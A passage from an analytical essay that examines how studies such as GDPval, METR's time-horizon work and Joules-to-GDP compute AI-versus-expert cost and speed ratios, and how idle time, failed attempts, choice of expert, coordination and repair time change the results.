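Servers have idle hours too. Zeinali and colleagues ran their tasks in batches of 20 that shared one server, and charged only for the time each batch took. They describe this as realistic for a busy service, and it probably is, but a small firm that rents the same server all day and uses it half the time would pay about twice as much per task. A study that counts the lawyer's idle time therefore needs to count the server's as well if the firm rents its own. It doesn't need to add idle time to an API price, because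 the developer bears the cost of unused capacity and presumably recovers it through the price.

### Failures that only one side pays for

*Joules-to-GDP* includes the cost of every AI run, even those that lose to the expert or run out of time, but counts only wins and ties as output. For the five legal tasks, it therefore spreads the cost of five runs over three successes. A business would count costs the same way, since it pays for the computing whether or not the result is any good.

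The expert's cost includes no such charge. Zeinali and colleagues say they don't assume the experts' deliverables are free of errors, but they price each one as a single success. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they don't allow for the human's work also being unsatisfactory. If one in five human deliverables had to be redone from scratch, and repeat attempts failed just as often, each usable one would cost 25% more than the baseline.

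The same problem affects baselines that use only successful attempts, such as METR's. To be consistent, a study can leave out failures for both humans and AI and compare the cost of a single attempt, or include them for both and compare the cost of a usable result.

Comparing costs on the same basis also requires defining failure the same way for humans and AI. In these studies, an AI deliverable loses if a judge prefers the expert's version, even when a client would have accepted the AI's. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look at a sample of GPT-5's losses, the experts most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. A human worker whose report is slightly worse than a colleague's still gets paid, and nobody redoes the report. Treating such losses as worthless overstates the AI's cost per usable result by an amount that depends on the client's standards.

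### Three meanings of an AI hour

Some studies compare hourly rates instead of the price per task. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. According to the abstract, some versions of ARTEMIS, the Stanford-led team's own agent system, cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional.

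The $18 version scored higher than half of the ten professionals. A second version, which used a mixture of models, beat nine of them but cost $59 an hour, only $1 less than a professional at $60.

But the $60 is only a wage, calculated by dividing an average salary of $125,034 on the job site Indeed by 2,080 hours. Applying the health department's default loading would double it to $120. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), a study of AI agents that attack simulated company networks, cites a wage of $53.09 from the same site, but adds that testing firms charge clients $100 to $300 an hour. Lin and colleagues paid each participant $2,000 for at least 10 hours of work, or up to $200 an hour. Depending on the rate used, the $59 agent therefore costs anywhere from about a fifth as much as a professional to about the same.

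An hour of ARTEMIS and an hour of a person's time also represent different amounts of work. ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and up to 8. Some of the professionals didn't work continuously, because they started an automated scan and came back later for the results. An hourly rate measures the cost of running ARTEMIS or employing a professional for an hour, but not how much either one finds in that time.

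Dividing by the study's scores, which reward serious and technically difficult findings, gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that everyone worked for 10 hours, the period on which the agents' scores are based:

| | Cost of 10 hours | Score | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ARTEMIS version | $182 | 53.2 | $3.42 |
| Stronger ARTEMIS version | $590 | 95.2 | $6.20 |
| Average professional, at the $60 wage | $601 | 61.2 | $9.82 |
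| Average professional, at the study's $2,000 fee | $2,000 | 61.2 | $32.66 |

By this measure, the stronger version costs a third less than the average professional on a bare wage, even though their hourly rates are almost equal. The cheaper version's advantage is slightly smaller per point (2.9 times) than per hour (3.3 times). These figures leave out the work of sorting through false alarms, which made up 45% of the cheaper version's reports and 18% of the stronger one's. They also leave out the cost of the researcher who watched the agents at all times. Paying someone $60 an hour to watch would make even the cheaper version more expensive than a professional, although a company might let one person watch several agents.

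In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "hourly" in a different sense. He takes the cost of running a model on a task at its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, and divides that cost by the time a human takes to do the task. The result is a cost per hour of human work, however long the AI runs.

Suppose that an agent costs $24 for each hour it runs and finishes a two-hour task in 10 minutes. The run costs $4, which is $24 per AI running hour but only $2 per hour of human work. The two rates differ by the speed ratio:

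cost per hour of human work = cost per running hour ÷ speed ratio

Ord's version is the right one to compare with a wage, because both prices then refer to the same amount of work. But this version depends on the estimate of human time. If the task estimated at two hours takes a person only one, the agent costs $4 per hour of human work, not $2. The $24 per running hour would not change.

Ord finds from a METR chart that a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. The AI models' lowest hourly costs range from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, but costs rise steeply on the hardest tasks each model can manage. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 costs $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it can manage. Ord concludes that the newest models may at first be too expensive to use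 for the longest tasks they can complete, and notes that they would still fail half of those tasks.

The highest of these figures are probably too high. As Ord points out, METR had only estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 at that point, using an older model's prices. Ord's method also divides a spending limit by the time horizon, and raising the limit can lengthen the horizon by letting the model finish some tasks that are much longer than the horizon itself. For example, a model might need a $40 limit to complete certain four-hour tasks, and those successes might raise its horizon to two hours. The method would then give $20 an hour, although the four-hour tasks cost only $10 per hour of human work. Typical two-hour tasks might cost far less than $40.

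*Joules-to-GDP* uses another measure of AI time, the "request-hour", which counts each task's running time separately. If 20 tasks run side by side for an hour, they use 20 request-hours, though the researchers rent the server for only one hour. GLM 5.2 averaged 22.7 minutes and $1.92 per task, or about $5 per request-hour.

The same model therefore has at least three hourly prices. The server costs $63 an hour at Amazon's rate, and one task running on it costs about $5 an hour. On the legal tasks, GLM 5.2 cost about $2 for each hour of a lawyer's work it replaced, including failed runs, and only this figure is comparable to a lawyer's hourly cost.

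## Which expert is timed: skill, context, tools and standard of work

A lawyer's hour costs about eleven times as much when priced at a litigator's rate instead of the median wage. The number of hours can vary just as much depending on who does the work. The clearest evidence comes from METR's own code, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to do the same small jobs.

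### Four small jobs in METR's code

Kwa and colleagues used five recent issues that METR's staff had to fix anyway and split one into two jobs. They recorded how long the maintainers took and had contractors attempt the same issues. Maintainers then graded the results as they would review a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant the change could be merged as it was, and 0.75 meant it could be merged despite small flaws. Work that needed minor changes before merging got 0.25, and work that needed a fundamental rewrite got 0.

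The paper gives contractor times for four of the six jobs:

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Make a statistical resampling method reweight its data | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Do one half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

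The lowest ratio, 5.7, comes from the only job the contractor didn't finish to a usable standard. Someone still had to correct the resampling change after those 113 minutes, so the true ratio is higher.

This is a very small sample, with four jobs and one contractor time for each, and the contractor for the split issue worked on a slightly different version. But chance alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If contractors' times vary about as much here as on METR's other tasks, a single attempt could easily take three or four times as long as is typical. Correcting for that would still leave most of these ratios at around 4 or 5.

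The difference in minutes between contractors and maintainers varied less than the ratio of their times. The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more, whether the maintainer took 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the project than a general slowness. One of the jobs without a contractor time took a maintainer 235 minutes. A contractor who needed 80 minutes more than that would take only about 1.3 times as long.

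The SWE-bench Verified times fit this pattern. On four problems estimated to take an engineer familiar with the code under 15 minutes, METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two problems estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours.

That is still only a handful of tasks, and some long jobs demand far more background knowledge than a short fix. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often need weeks at a company before they contribute much, so it would be a mistake to apply the 5-to-18 range to work that takes days. It is safer to conclude that the speed ratio for a very short task can depend mostly on whether the person already knew the project.

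### Separating skill, context and incentive

A person can be slow because they lack skill, lack context or have little reason to hurry. Kwa and colleagues count knowledge as context only if most outside experts lack it. When a software package breaks, for example, its maintainer may remember a similar bug and know which file to open and whether the organisation would accept a quick patch.

By that definition, context doesn't explain the whole gap. Some contractors had to find out what DVC was, a widely available tool for tracking data files, or remind themselves how bootstrapping, a standard statistical method, was defined. An outside data scientist would probably have known both. Contractors better suited to the work would have finished faster, even without inside knowledge.

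METR designs its ordinary tasks to require little context, but unfamiliarity still slows people down. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 sessions and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up or recalling things they needed, such as how to forward network traffic from one port to another. METR's computer environment may also have slowed people who were used to their own machines and shortcuts.

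The effect of incentives on baseline times is harder to predict. Higher pay might make people concentrate and finish sooner. But METR's reviewers saw participants give up on tasks that seemed within their ability, and METR excludes failed attempts from its baseline times. If higher pay persuaded those people to continue for another five hours and succeed, their times would be counted and the baseline would get longer.

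Comparing maintainers with contractors can't separate these causes, because the two groups differed in all of them. A study could separate them by giving each contractor a series of issues from one project, in random order, and offering some contractors a larger bonus. If the contractors' times fell towards the maintainers' after a few issues, lack of context would be the main cause. If their times stayed high even with the larger bonus, skill would be the likelier cause.

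The distinction matters because employers can hire a more skilled person or pay more for speed, but context mostly comes from time spent on the project. An AI agent that sees only the task description lacks context too. Comparing it with a contractor is therefore a fair test of ability, but misleading for a company whose own staff already know the code.

### Veterans, mid-career contractors and junior staff

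The main studies that time or question experts use very different people:

| Study | Experience | Knowledge of the job |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 14 years on average | Reported on work like their own past projects |
| METR's longer tasks | About 5 years on average | Saw only the instructions and files |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Stand-ins for junior office workers | Saw only the request and files |

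Zhou and colleagues chose office tasks that an entry-level worker, assistant or intern could typically do, and their average is 2.32 hours. GDPval's average of almost seven hours comes from people with long careers. If an AI system were 20 times as fast in both studies, the two results would not be equivalent, because the human hours reflect different levels of experience.

Differences in seniority affect speed ratios more than cost ratios if pay rises with speed. If a junior analyst takes 6 hours at $30 an hour and a senior one takes 3 hours at $60, both cost $180. Timing the senior analyst instead of the junior one halves the AI's speed ratio but leaves the cost ratio unchanged.

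Multiplying hours by a wage gives an accurate cost only if both figures describe the same expert. GDPval's wages are probably too low for its senior experts. Kwa and colleagues may use a rate that is too high for theirs, $143.61 an hour, based on the average salary of a Google engineer at grade L4. At that rate, the contractor's 81 minutes on the plotting error cost $194 and the maintainer's 5 minutes cost $12.

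The researchers use this hourly rate to show that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would. For the plotting error, a tenth of the contractor's cost is about $19, so an AI run at that price would cost more than the maintainer. The comparison is reasonable for a company that would otherwise hire a well-paid outsider, but it doesn't show that AI is cheaper than an engineer who knows the code.

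### The dispute over METR's baselines

METR's time horizons have attracted a lot of attention, and so has the quality of the human times behind them. METR itself names errors in both directions:

| If METR had instead | Its task times would be |
|---|---|
| Timed people who already knew the project | Shorter |
| Timed top engineers, such as staff at AI companies | Shorter |
| Timed average software engineers | Longer |
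| Taken account of failed attempts | Longer |

METR says on its page of current results that its human times are probably too long. Its note on the limits of time horizons adds that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors. But the original paper describes the contractors as probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the times too short for anyone interested in typical staff.

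Critics have focused on the weak incentives. One reanalysis of METR's data, posted online around the turn of 2026, estimated the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than METR's human participants, rather than the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours, was more reliable than the participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours.

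For Claude Opus 4.5, the same method gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The reason is in the formula. If *d* is the task length in minutes, the analysis models the chance of success as

*p* = σ(α + β log₂ *d*)

where α sets the success rate on very short tasks and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If α<sub>h</sub> and β<sub>h</sub> are the values for the human participants, the two curves cross where

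log₂ *d* = (α<sub>h</sub> − α) ÷ (β − β<sub>h</sub>)

The slopes were −0.40 for Claude and −0.38 for the humans, so the calculation divides by a difference of only 0.02. If the difference had been 0.03, the answer would have been roughly a century.

The author then tested how much the result depended on the quality of the human baseline. METR's data imply that its participants would complete about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If people with better incentives completed 50% of those tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 would be more reliable than those people only on tasks of up to 36 minutes.

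One reader objected that Claude was clearly not a superhuman programmer and that its very long time horizon probably resulted from unusually poor performance on some short tasks. The author replied that the analysis had never claimed Claude was even at human level. The author thought Claude had caught up with METR's existing participants, who were not well motivated, and concluded that METR needed better human baselines. The author also argued that with the stronger hypothetical baseline, models would still be projected to overtake people at every task length by late 2026, instead of early 2026.

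The drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes is good evidence that data from METR's participants can't support a claim that AI has reached "human level". It is much weaker evidence about speed ratios, because the reanalysis changes how often people succeed but not the recorded task times. Nobody in this exchange had timed better-paid experts on the same tasks.

METR's trend is more robust than its comparison of AI with people. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the fastest time for each task, then only the slowest, then only the participants whose ability they trusted most, and got largely the same results.

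METR's times may therefore be too long or too short, depending on whose work they are meant to measure. Freelancers also start without context, so its absence is not an error for freelance work, but excluding failures probably makes the times too short. For employees who know the code, the times are probably too long, especially on short tasks.

### Experts who already use AI

Many professionals now use AI, so comparing an AI system with an expert working without AI may no longer reflect the choice employers face. Zeinali and colleagues therefore compared GLM 5.2's work on GDPval's public tasks with two sets of expert work, one done without AI and the other done with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 through an ordinary chat website.

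Experts assisted by Claude took about 23% less time on average than unassisted experts, including the time they spent waiting for Claude. GLM 5.2 won or tied about half as often against the assisted experts' work as against the unassisted experts' work.

Both differences reduce the model's apparent value. The study's main measure is net value per joule, which is the dollar value of the model's successful work minus its computing cost, divided by the energy it used. The researchers calculated it for every combination of the two standards and the two sets of times:

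| Net value per megajoule | Priced at unassisted times | Priced at assisted times |
|---|---|---|
| Judged against unassisted work | $168 | $85 |
| Judged against assisted work | $69 | $50 |

The model's output, cost and energy use are the same in all four cells. Changing both the standard and the times cuts the result from $168 to $50, or by 70% (margin of error 54% to 83%).

The amount of the fall due to each change depends on which change is made first, because a shorter expert time makes no difference on a task that the model has already lost. Raising the standard first removes $99, and using the shorter times then removes another $19. Using the shorter times first removes $83, and raising the standard then removes another $35. Averaged over the two orders, the higher standard accounts for 57% of the fall and the shorter times for 43%.

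The fall from $168 to $85 is surprisingly large for experts who took only 23% less time. Both figures cover only the tasks that GLM 5.2 won or tied against unassisted work, so the assisted experts must have been much faster on those tasks than on the rest. Perhaps AI saves experts the most time on work that a model can also do alone.

The choice of people may also have contributed, because different experts did the assisted and unassisted work. An expert who struggles with a task tends to work slowly and produce a weak result that a model can easily beat. A different expert would probably have been faster on that task even without Claude, so the 23% isn't a clean measure of how much time AI saves. It is weaker still because it is unclear whether anyone timed the unassisted experts. A better test would randomly decide, for each task, whether an expert may use AI.

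On tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert, it still took about 84% less time (a speed ratio of about 6). However, it was not reliable. When the researchers ran every task four times and gave credit only if at least three results matched the assisted expert's, the successful work was worth less than the computing cost.

On tasks where at least one of the four runs matched the assisted expert, the model saved 1.24 hours per task compared with an unassisted expert. About 0.43 hours of this is the difference between the unassisted and assisted experts, and the other 0.80 is the difference between the assisted expert and the model. A firm whose staff already use AI can save only the 0.80 hours by automating the task, so the unassisted baseline would overstate its saving by about 55%.

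Zeinali and colleagues still use the unassisted expert for their main results because that baseline doesn't depend on a particular AI product, which makes it easier to compare models released at different times. An assisted baseline is closer to many real workplaces, but it needs updating whenever the assistants improve. A study that doesn't control its participants' use of AI loses both the easier comparison and the closer match to real workplaces.

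### Comparing times at equal quality

An expert's completion time means little unless the standard of the work is also known. A designer might sketch a usable chart in 20 minutes but spend three hours on one for publication. Comparing the time an AI takes to produce a first draft with those three hours overstates the AI's speed, because the draft is unfinished.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested how close six models came to the standard it expects of its own staff. It gave them 11 tasks from its work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

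A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

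A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI has done 65% of the work, because two drafts with the same score may need very different amounts of correction. Suppose an employee needs 6 hours to write a research article and a model writes one in 10 minutes. The model is 36 times as fast if only drafting time is counted. If the employee then needs 2 hours to bring the draft up to standard, the ratio falls to 2.8. If the model chose a poor research question and the employee has to spend 5 hours on the article, the ratio is only 1.2.

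A study can avoid this problem by finding out how long a person takes to reach the AI's standard. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, people scored 27.79 points out of 100 and the best model scored 17.91. Zhou and colleagues recorded how long people took to finish, which was 2.32 hours, but a fairer speed ratio would use the time they took to reach 17.91 points. If points rose in proportion to time, which is a crude assumption, that would be about 1.5 hours, and the speed ratio would fall by more than a third.

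Another solution is to compare the AI with a person who works to the same standard. If a Claude model analyses a data centre as well as a contractor but not as well as an employee, the right comparison is the contractor's time and fee. If the model meets neither standard, a speed ratio measures only how quickly it produces a draft.

The choice of grader can also affect whether two pieces of work are judged equally good. Kwa and colleagues had both maintainers and contractors score submissions for METR's internal issues. The maintainers' scores correlated 88–91% with one another, compared with 50–60% for the contractors'. Contractors may miss problems that a change will cause elsewhere in the code, so their approval is weaker evidence that an AI and a maintainer did equally good work.

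### Choosing the expert for the question

A company that wants to know how much AI would save should time the person who does the work now, with their usual tools, including any AI, and their knowledge of the project. In METR's plotting error example, that person is the maintainer who needed 5 minutes.

The contractor's 81 minutes on a first job are the better baseline for a client that has no suitable staff and would realistically have to hire someone. They include the time spent learning the project, which the client would also have to pay for. A contractor who returns for a tenth issue in the same code may be nearly as fast as a maintainer, so a client with regular work should spread the cost of that learning over all the jobs.

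Low-context times may also be better for predicting which tasks AI can complete. In METR's test, the AI models' success rates were roughly as expected from the contractors' times, but not from the maintainers' times. Adding comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet the models never fully succeeded in about 30 attempts. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may have less trouble with an unfamiliar codebase.

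To support a claim that AI outperforms human experts in general, a study needs to compare AI with the best people available, and give them enough time, good pay and their own tools. Such people are often a poor baseline for costs, since few clients could hire them. But a study that finds only that a model is faster than contractors who are new to the code and free to give up doesn't show that the model would beat an expert who knows the project and wants to finish.

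## Coordination, waiting and checking that the clock leaves out

Even with the right expert, a study usually times only part of the job. A firm that needs a market report also spends time deciding what the report should cover, finding the data, reviewing the draft and asking for changes. When AI writes the report, some of this work disappears and some remains, but people also have new work to do.

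### A market report from request to acceptance

In the invented example of the market report, an analyst took 5 hours in a timed session. Suppose that the analyst is an employee and a manager asks for the report. The whole job might take the two of them about ten hours:

| Step | Working time | Usually on a benchmark's clock? |
|---|---|---|
| Both meet for half an hour to agree what the report should cover | 60 min | No |
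| The analyst finds last year's report and gets access to the sales data | 60 min | Rarely |
| The analyst writes the report | 300 min | Yes |
| The analyst asks questions and the manager answers | 20 min | No |
| The manager reviews the draft | 45 min | No |
| The analyst revises it | 90 min | Rarely |
| The analyst hands it over and explains it to the sales team | 30 min | No |
| Total | 605 min | |

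Waiting adds no working time if the analyst does something else in the meantime, but it can account for most of the elapsed time. If the manager takes a day to answer the questions and two more to read the draft, an approved report takes at least three days, even if an AI agent writes it in 10 minutes.

APEX-Agents shows how a measured time can leave out coordination. Vidgen and colleagues timed people only after the planning, emails and revisions were finished. The AI agents also get the files that this work produced, along with a single request and an instruction that they can't ask for help or clarification.

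Other benchmarks exclude tasks that require coordination. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that involves communication between people or extensive unwritten knowledge, and none of Kwa and colleagues' tasks involve dealing with other people. A few human baselines cover more of the job. The times in OmegaUse-OfficeVal include revisions, and a contractor's price normally covers some contact with the client.

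### How bankers, consultants and lawyers spend their time

To design realistic tasks, Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 professionals, with 10.8 years of experience on average, what share of their time they spend on different kinds of work. Core activities, such as financial modelling or legal research, took less than half:

| | All | Investment bankers and analysts | Consultants | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
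| Core activities | 47.4% | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| Meetings | 14.3% | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% |
| Communication | 13.5% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% |
| Administration | 10.5% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| Learning | 9.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Non-productive time | 5.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

Not every task takes twice its measured time, because a lawyer's training course or expense claim isn't part of any particular contract review, and some contracts need no meeting. Meetings and communication together take about 0.6 hours for each hour of core work, so a 5-hour task would come with about 3 hours of them on average if all of that time were for specific tasks.

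Consultants spent almost a fifth of their core time on customer contact and on feedback and review for staff, so "core activities" include some of the coordination that a timed session excludes.

Adding meeting time can also count the same cost twice. For example, the earlier figure of about $200 for an hour of a lawyer's client work already includes the cost of meetings.

The survey relies on people's impressions of their own working time, so it has the same weaknesses as self-reported durations. All participants came from Mercor's marketplace for expert work, which may attract people with unusual schedules. Calendars, email records and work diaries would give more reliable figures.

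Even rough shares help show how far a task-level speed ratio carries over to a whole job. If AI did all the core work instantly and nothing else changed, 52.6% of the working time would remain, so even a speed ratio of 100 on core tasks would let people get through their work at most 1.9 times as fast.

The estimated overall speed-up also depends on whether people were already using AI when they reported these shares. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours coding with an AI agent, at 4 times the usual speed, and 4 hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 20 hours, so the researcher is 2.5 times as fast overall. But if the researcher had split the day equally before using AI, the coding would shrink from 4 hours to 1, and the researcher would be 1.6 times as fast overall.

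### Time that only a test requires

A timed session can also include work that an employee wouldn't have to do. METR's recordings showed that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer can take 25–75% of the time on a short task. On a ten-minute task, that leaves 2.5 to 7.5 minutes for everything else. If an AI agent takes one minute, its speed ratio is 10 when all ten minutes are counted, but could be as low as 2.5 when compared with an employee who already knows what to do and where to put the result.

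Some of this reading is realistic, since an employee has to read a request too. But Kwa and colleagues point out that the overhead is partly fixed and has little to do with a task's difficulty. It therefore distorts measurements of short tasks most.

The extra time spent reading instructions doesn't make up for the missing meetings. A short coding fix may need no meetings, so the measured time is longer than an employee would need. A week-long project may need many, and reading the instructions takes only a tiny part of the total time, so the measured time may be too short.

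Leaving out coordination can also make AI look more reliable than it would be at work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether circumstances change during the work. AI models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people equally long. The models improved at similar rates on both, so the omission affects claims about current savings more than claims about trends.

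### Writing the brief is work too

Someone had to write the full task descriptions in GDPval's prompts. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much these descriptions help by cutting them to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions left out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with these versions, and graders found that it struggled to work out the missing context.

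The experiment measured quality, not time, and tested only GPT-5 on the short prompts, so it can't show how long the missing details took to write or whether people would have needed them as much. An experienced employee probably knows where the company keeps its sales figures and what its reports look like, but a contractor on a first job may need almost as much explanation as the AI.

GDPval's speed ratios leave out the time spent writing the brief for both the expert and the AI. This favours the AI even if both need the same brief. In the market report example, the agent takes 10 minutes and the analyst takes 300, a speed ratio of 30. If a manager spends 30 minutes writing the brief in either case, the times become 40 and 330 minutes, and the ratio falls to about 8 because the extra half hour quadruples the agent's time but adds only a tenth to the analyst's.

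### Only the difference in overhead changes the saving

Leaving out meetings, review and revisions understates the expert's cost. Adding them only to the human side exaggerates the benefit of AI, because a firm that gives the job to an AI agent still needs most of them, as well as someone to write instructions and check the output.

Suppose that the analyst hands the market report to an agent and takes responsibility for the result:

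| Step | Analyst writes it | Agent writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope, finding data, manager's review and handover | 195 min | 195 min |
| Writing instructions for the agent | 0 | 30 min |
| Producing the draft | 300 min | 10 min |
| Questions and answers | 20 min | 0 |
| Analyst's check of the agent's draft | 0 | 90 min |
| Revisions | 90 min | 60 min |
| Total | 605 min | 385 min |

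The agent saves 290 minutes of production time. But other work takes 305 minutes without the agent and 375 with it, which is 70 minutes more, so the net saving is 220 minutes. The 195 minutes that are the same either way don't affect the saving.

They do affect a ratio, however. Charging the agent only for the additional 70 minutes gives 300 ÷ 80, or a speed ratio of 3.75 for the writing and its consequences. Including every step gives 605 ÷ 385, or about 1.6 for the whole job. Both ratios are correct, but an employer who wants to know how many more reports the team could finish needs the 1.6. (The agent's 10 minutes would not even count as labour if the analyst did something else while it ran.)

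AI can also reduce overhead. If the agent's draft needed only a 20-minute check and no revisions, the total would fall to 255 minutes, saving 350 minutes, which is more than the 300 the analyst spent writing. A study that omits coordination and checking can therefore overstate or understate the time AI saves. Determining which requires recording the time people spend on these steps with and without AI.

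The manager's 45-minute review is easy to treat inconsistently. Patwardhan and colleagues count an expert's assessment of the AI's work but not any review of the human's, although they note that such reviews are common. In the example, the analyst's 90-minute check is the only work that using AI adds.

### How long AI-written code takes to fix

The time spent repairing AI output is harder to estimate than the time spent reading it. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and 4 hours to resolve each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

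The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge without further work. They estimated that fixing a submission would take a person 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests.

All four submissions had inadequate tests of their own. Three also had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. A benchmark that runs only the maintainers' tests would count these submissions as needing no further human work.

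Even if the agent had taken no time, 42 minutes of repairs would limit the speed ratio to about 1.9. For the four that passed the tests, the limit would be 3, assuming those issues would have taken the maintainers the average time, though they may have been easier.

The estimates also show that a failed attempt can still be useful. None of the 15 submissions could be merged unchanged, so if every failure had to be redone from scratch, the agent would save no time. METR's estimates imply a saving of 36 minutes per issue, before subtracting the time spent instructing the agent and finding out what is wrong with its code.

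METR calls the figures very rough. They could be too low for ordinary use, because the researchers could spot problems more easily by comparing each submission with the maintainer's finished solution, which a developer checking new code wouldn't have. They could also be too high, because maintainers might fix the same problems faster than the researchers, and both projects set higher standards for tests and documentation than many companies do.

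Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model, so the 42-minute repair time for its output shouldn't be used for current models. Hong's tests at Epoch AI showed that newer models' output still needs repairs. A study of a current model needs new repair times, preferably obtained by timing people as they fix its output.

### Timing people who run several agents

Many developers now start an AI agent on one issue and work on another while it runs, which makes it unclear how much of their time each issue took.

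Suppose a developer has agents working on two issues from 9 to 10 o'clock and switches between them. Each issue would have taken 45 minutes by hand, so the developer did 90 minutes' worth of work in an hour, which is 1.5 times as fast as without AI. But going by start and finish times, each issue took 60 minutes, a third longer than by hand, so AI seems to have slowed the developer down.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in the follow-up to its 2025 developer trial. In the new study, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks and again reported how long each one took. Some found this difficult when using agents, because they often worked on something unrelated while they waited. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

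The study estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both margins of error include no effect. METR believes the true benefit is probably larger, mainly because of which tasks and people are missing from the data. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

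Developers' choices about which tasks to submit also remove some of the longest human times. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The 20 hours is only the developer's guess, and the study can't measure the actual time unless someone does the work unaided. The unaided times that remain come disproportionately from tasks where people expect AI to help less.

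For its analysis of coding sessions, METR tried measuring how long people were paying attention instead. It used 5,305 transcripts from seven members of its technical staff, divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, no matter how many agents the person was directing. In the example of the two issues, this method would record at most one hour of work in total.

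The windows are a crude measure. They count ten minutes for someone who types a ten-second message and leaves for lunch, but may count none for someone who spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing. Automatically generated messages can also look as if a person typed them, although METR found no obvious cases in a sample of 100 from its heaviest user of such automation.

Based on this measure and an AI model's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI, the staff appeared to finish their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. METR treats the figures as soft upper limits on the real gain, partly because people may use spare agents for work of little value. It also suggests that trials in which developers handle one issue at a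 time may underestimate how much AI can help them.

A newer design avoids having to divide a person's time between tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

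Participants in the pilot all had the same task, so they couldn't hold back the work they least wanted to do without AI. But the pilot provides no human baseline because it compared two AI models. A similar trial with an unaided group could provide one if METR found enough people willing to work without AI. It would also need to record elapsed time, since two people who each spend eight active hours may finish days apart if one waits much longer for the AI agents.

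## How errors in the baseline change a published ratio

Time spent checking and repairing AI output can erase almost all of a large speed advantage, and what remains may depend heavily on the human baseline. GDPval's 2025 result for GPT-5 is a good example to recalculate because Patwardhan and colleagues publish the necessary figures. GPT-5 is an old model, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show what AI can do now.

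### Rebuilding the result for GPT-5

The calculation needs four averages, for time and again for cost:

| Symbol | Meaning | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* | An expert does the task | 404 min | $361 |
| *R* | An expert reviews the AI's deliverable | 109 min | $86 |
| *M* | The AI makes one attempt | about 4.5 min | about $0.76 |
| *w* | Win rate of the AI against the expert | 39% | 39% |

Dividing *H* by the paper's naive ratios, 90 for speed and 474 for cost, gives the values of *M*. The researchers ran each model three times per task through the API and averaged the response times and invoiced costs.

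The naive ratio is *H* ÷ *M*. For the reviewed ratio, Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who runs GPT-5 once and reviews the result. If it is worse than what a human would have produced, which happens with probability 1 − *w*, the expert throws it away and does the whole task by hand:

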